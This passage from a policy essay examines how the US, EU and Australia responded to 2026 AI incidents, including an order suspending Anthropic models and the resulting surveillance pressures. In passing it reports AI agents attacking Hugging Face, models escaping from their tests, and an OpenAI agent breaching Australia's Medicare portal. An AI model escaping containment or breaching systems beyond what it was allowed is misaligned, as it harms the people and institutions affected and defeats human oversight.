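Anthropic chose to cut off access for everyone, but other companies had a reason to prepare for the next order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider controls for checking users' nationality, and suggests identifying which employees and contractors with access to the models are foreign nationals. Once companies have built such systems, a later government could use them for other purposes at little cost, as Volokh's account of falling costs predicts.

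Some users suspected that the checks had already begun, because Anthropic had just changed its privacy policy to require some people to prove their age or identity. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* gives good reasons to doubt the connection. Anthropic had announced measures against underage users the previous December and described its identity checks in April. An Anthropic engineer said the change affected few users and had nothing to do with the order. The company also accepts driver's licenses, which usually do not prove citizenship.

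The order ended after 18 days. A longer one would probably have forced Anthropic to choose between keeping its best models offline for months and asking customers for passports.

### Improvised power or punishment

Many observers thought officials had improvised because they had no proper law. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had only set up a voluntary program in which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only private orders to one company at a time. Rozenshtein concluded that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress must give it standards and a process.

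Opponents of regulation also disliked the order. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* reports that Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer called it a "Sword of Damocles" over every laboratory.

This reading supports part of the early-oversight argument. The country had no federal law on dangerous models, officials became alarmed, and they used a secret letter with no published standard. But the administration had helped create the gap in May 2025, when it rescinded a rule that would have put some model weights under export control. Kessler told the House committee in July 2026 that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security, and that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary program. Officials who value this discretion might keep using it after Congress passes a safety law.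 Even the FRONTIER Act's limit on other powers might not stop them, since Lutnick gave foreign military use as his reason.

Others saw the June order as further government punishment of Anthropic, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

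This suspicion gained weight on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the actions of February and March were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The entire official justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which the government had stopped defending (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)). Her ruling did not cover the June order, which came from a different department.

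Other evidence suggests that the government was not mainly trying to punish Anthropic. The warning came from a company that had invested in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had first asked Anthropic to repair Fable or withdraw it, and that Anthropic had refused. The government also lifted the order quickly, though it had its own reason to, since a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry.

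Officials probably had mixed motives. Amazon's finding probably started the episode, and hostility toward Anthropic probably made them less patient. Dean Ball said at the time that he couldn't tell whether it was an attack on one company or extreme caution about national security. Because Lutnick did not have to publish his evidence or apply a common standard, outsiders had little to judge by.

The earlier dispute helps show what a statute can do about this. Congress had already set out a procedure for designating a supplier a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon later conceded that it had made procedural errors. The law did not prevent the abuse, but a judge could enforce it. She suspended the measures in March and ended them permanently in August. A separate designation under another statute was still in force in early September, according to *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee,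 Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). A law that limits officials may therefore be worth having even if some officials ignore it, provided the targeted company can afford to sue.

### Washington after the attack on Hugging Face

Unlike the jailbreak, the July attack caused damage, but no comparable order followed. By August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while members of Congress complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy (Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

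In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's survival. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited the attacks by AI agents when they asked for a vote on their bill for a federal program to assess AI systems. Members of both parties promoted other bills. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess, and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

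Companies instead accepted a "morally binding" accord at the White House that month. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026), who supports stricter rules, describes the government's new testing program as secret, voluntary and too weak. She puts the testing center's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. The White House's SI Force has an audit deadline of December 31, 2026, so its work is not yet evidence for either side.

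In addition to the bills already pending, lawmakers had by early December put forward a bill requiring an off switch for the most powerful models and a proposal for federal hazard levels. These measures would regulate companies and do not resemble the surveillance of the public that followed September 11.

The secret arrangements are harder to judge. They might cover only tests of models or also include information about customers. The NSA's collection of telephone records stayed hidden for years, so the absence of any known program to monitor AI users in late 2026 is only weak evidence that none exists.

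### Europe and Australia

The European Union already had a statute, the AI Act, and OpenAI disclosed the July attack publicly and reported it to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. The Next Web wrote that by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. In December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

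This is close to what supporters of early oversight hope for. The Commission used powers that lawmakers had already debated, and it questioned the companies whose models had caused the incidents. It did not withdraw any models or ask who was using them. But the Commission took months, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, which might include the tests the models escaped from. If they are right, it was partly luck that OpenAI made its report.

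Australia had no equivalent of the AI Act. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached the country's Medicare portal in June and that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government then began planning stricter rules for AI. A duty to report such incidents to the affected country would have prevented the three-month delay.

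Australia's response also weakens the idea that governments improvise powers when they lack a statute. Australia had no AI law and its government had been left uninformed for months, yet it issued no known order against the model and took no emergency measures. This may be because it had less power over a company based in the United States.

### What else could explain the differences

Europe had an AI law and the United States did not, but several other differences between them could also explain why Europe acted calmly and the United States acted harshly.

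The American order came a month before the attack on Hugging Face and responded to a fear of what hackers might do, rather than to a similar event. After the attack, Washington was no harsher than Brussels. The administration that issued the order was also already fighting Anthropic in court.

The institutions also differ. The European Commission has no army or spy agency, and the EU's member states remain responsible for national security. An American cabinet secretary who worries about foreign intelligence services can readily use export law. Europe was also dealing with foreign companies whose most serious failures happened outside Europe.

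The United States also had some oversight. California's disclosure law had been in force since January, and Anthropic had already shared its model with government testers. The American case therefore allows a comparison between a comprehensive law and partial oversight, but it provides little evidence about having no rules at all. With so few governments to compare and one unusual order, nobody can separate the effect of the comprehensive law from other factors.

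Officials who already had a flexible power made the year's fastest response without new legislation, while Congress spent the rest of the year discussing bills. If a catastrophe followed the same pattern, officials would first act under existing law, and the surveillance statute feared by supporters of early oversight would come later.

### Measures that reached users

The clearest pressure to monitor users came after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives, and the company then promised to refer more such cases to the police. This was formally company policy, but when a company changes its policy under pressure from a minister, its review of private conversations comes close to surveillance at a state's demand.

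Eight deaths thus led to more pressure to watch users than the attack on Hugging Face did, although the attack was a much clearer failure of control over AI. The responses to the anthrax letters, a deliberate attack, and to the accident at Three Mile Island differed in the same way.

The end of the June order also affected users, because Anthropic promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its reports on malicious users before publishing them. The promise strengthened an existing practice. Anthropic had already been sharing some intelligence with the authorities, and its September report covers misuse in seven areas, from fraud to biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). A report on a pattern of misuse need not name anyone, but officials could now try to extend the arrangement.

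Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a requirement it introduced before the government intervened. Police could seek these records, as they did with data from Singapore's contact-tracing app.

Some supporters of oversight want to go further than testing models. Kornbluh, for example, suggests in a newsletter that AI companies could be required to identify their customers, as banks are. Critics expect oversight to grow in this way.

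Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups want the U.S. government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status it gives to dams, nuclear facilities and hospitals. The designation would make it easier for AI companies and federal law enforcement to share information about citizens. His sources say its main effect would be more surveillance of people who criticize AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation, also called for the designation in August, arguing that so many other essential services now depend on AI.

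The status also has ordinary uses, such as warning power companies about a cyberattack. Boguslaw's sources are unnamed. A narrow version could cover technical details of attacks and exclude information about protesters. Without such a limit, a measure that people support for safety could be used for political surveillance before any catastrophe.

### Surveillance with no AI disaster behind it

Much of the growth in surveillance had nothing to do with AI incidents. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) describes federal agencies legally buying personal data in bulk, and networks of cameras that record license plates. He imagines a government combining these with AI to identify and arrest protesters, and argues that all the necessary technology already exists and is widely used. When the NSA collected telephone records, it had more data than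 it could analyze in real time, a limit that AI largely removes.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is further evidence, because the Pentagon tried to remove a contractual barrier to mass surveillance of Americans when there had been no disaster to justify the change. In late 2025 it insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the one on mass surveillance, partly because it thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with Americans' data. The Pentagon said it would not let a supplier veto its decisions, and the court record does not establish that it planned such surveillance.

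The worked example with invented numbers assumed that, without a disaster, surveillance would grow only if the safety rules did. If agencies expand surveillance for other reasons, the expansion adds the same amount whether or not governments adopt modest oversight now, so the comparison doesn't change. But agencies would also have more surveillance tools ready if a catastrophe happened, and disclosure rules for AI developers would not remove those tools. Limits on buying personal data, which Amodei has proposed, would address that problem directly.

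### Planning for the day after

AI companies are preparing for a much worse event than any in 2026. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately worked through how the public and politicians might revolt after a catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water (Political Wire, *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt*, 2026).

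If Kingdon's account of policy windows is right, companies that prepare this early will be well placed to shape the laws that follow, but their interests would only partly match the public's. A company trying to avoid a breakup or a ban might offer to monitor its customers, because monitoring would place the blame on misuse and let the company keep selling its models. The Political Wire writer doubts that preparation would help, and expects the public to demand that the companies be broken up once it blames AI for failing infrastructure.

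Some people who want stricter rules have similar ideas. The April article in The Progressive calls for legislation "on the shelf", ready to pass as soon as a crisis makes it politically possible. It also says that no government body has the power to act against a dangerous system. The June order came close to disproving that claim within ten weeks.

A cyberattack is also the kind of disaster most likely to lead to surveillance. Privacy groups that want to influence the response would need their own bill ready beforehand, with limits on collecting AI conversations and an end date for any emergency monitoring.
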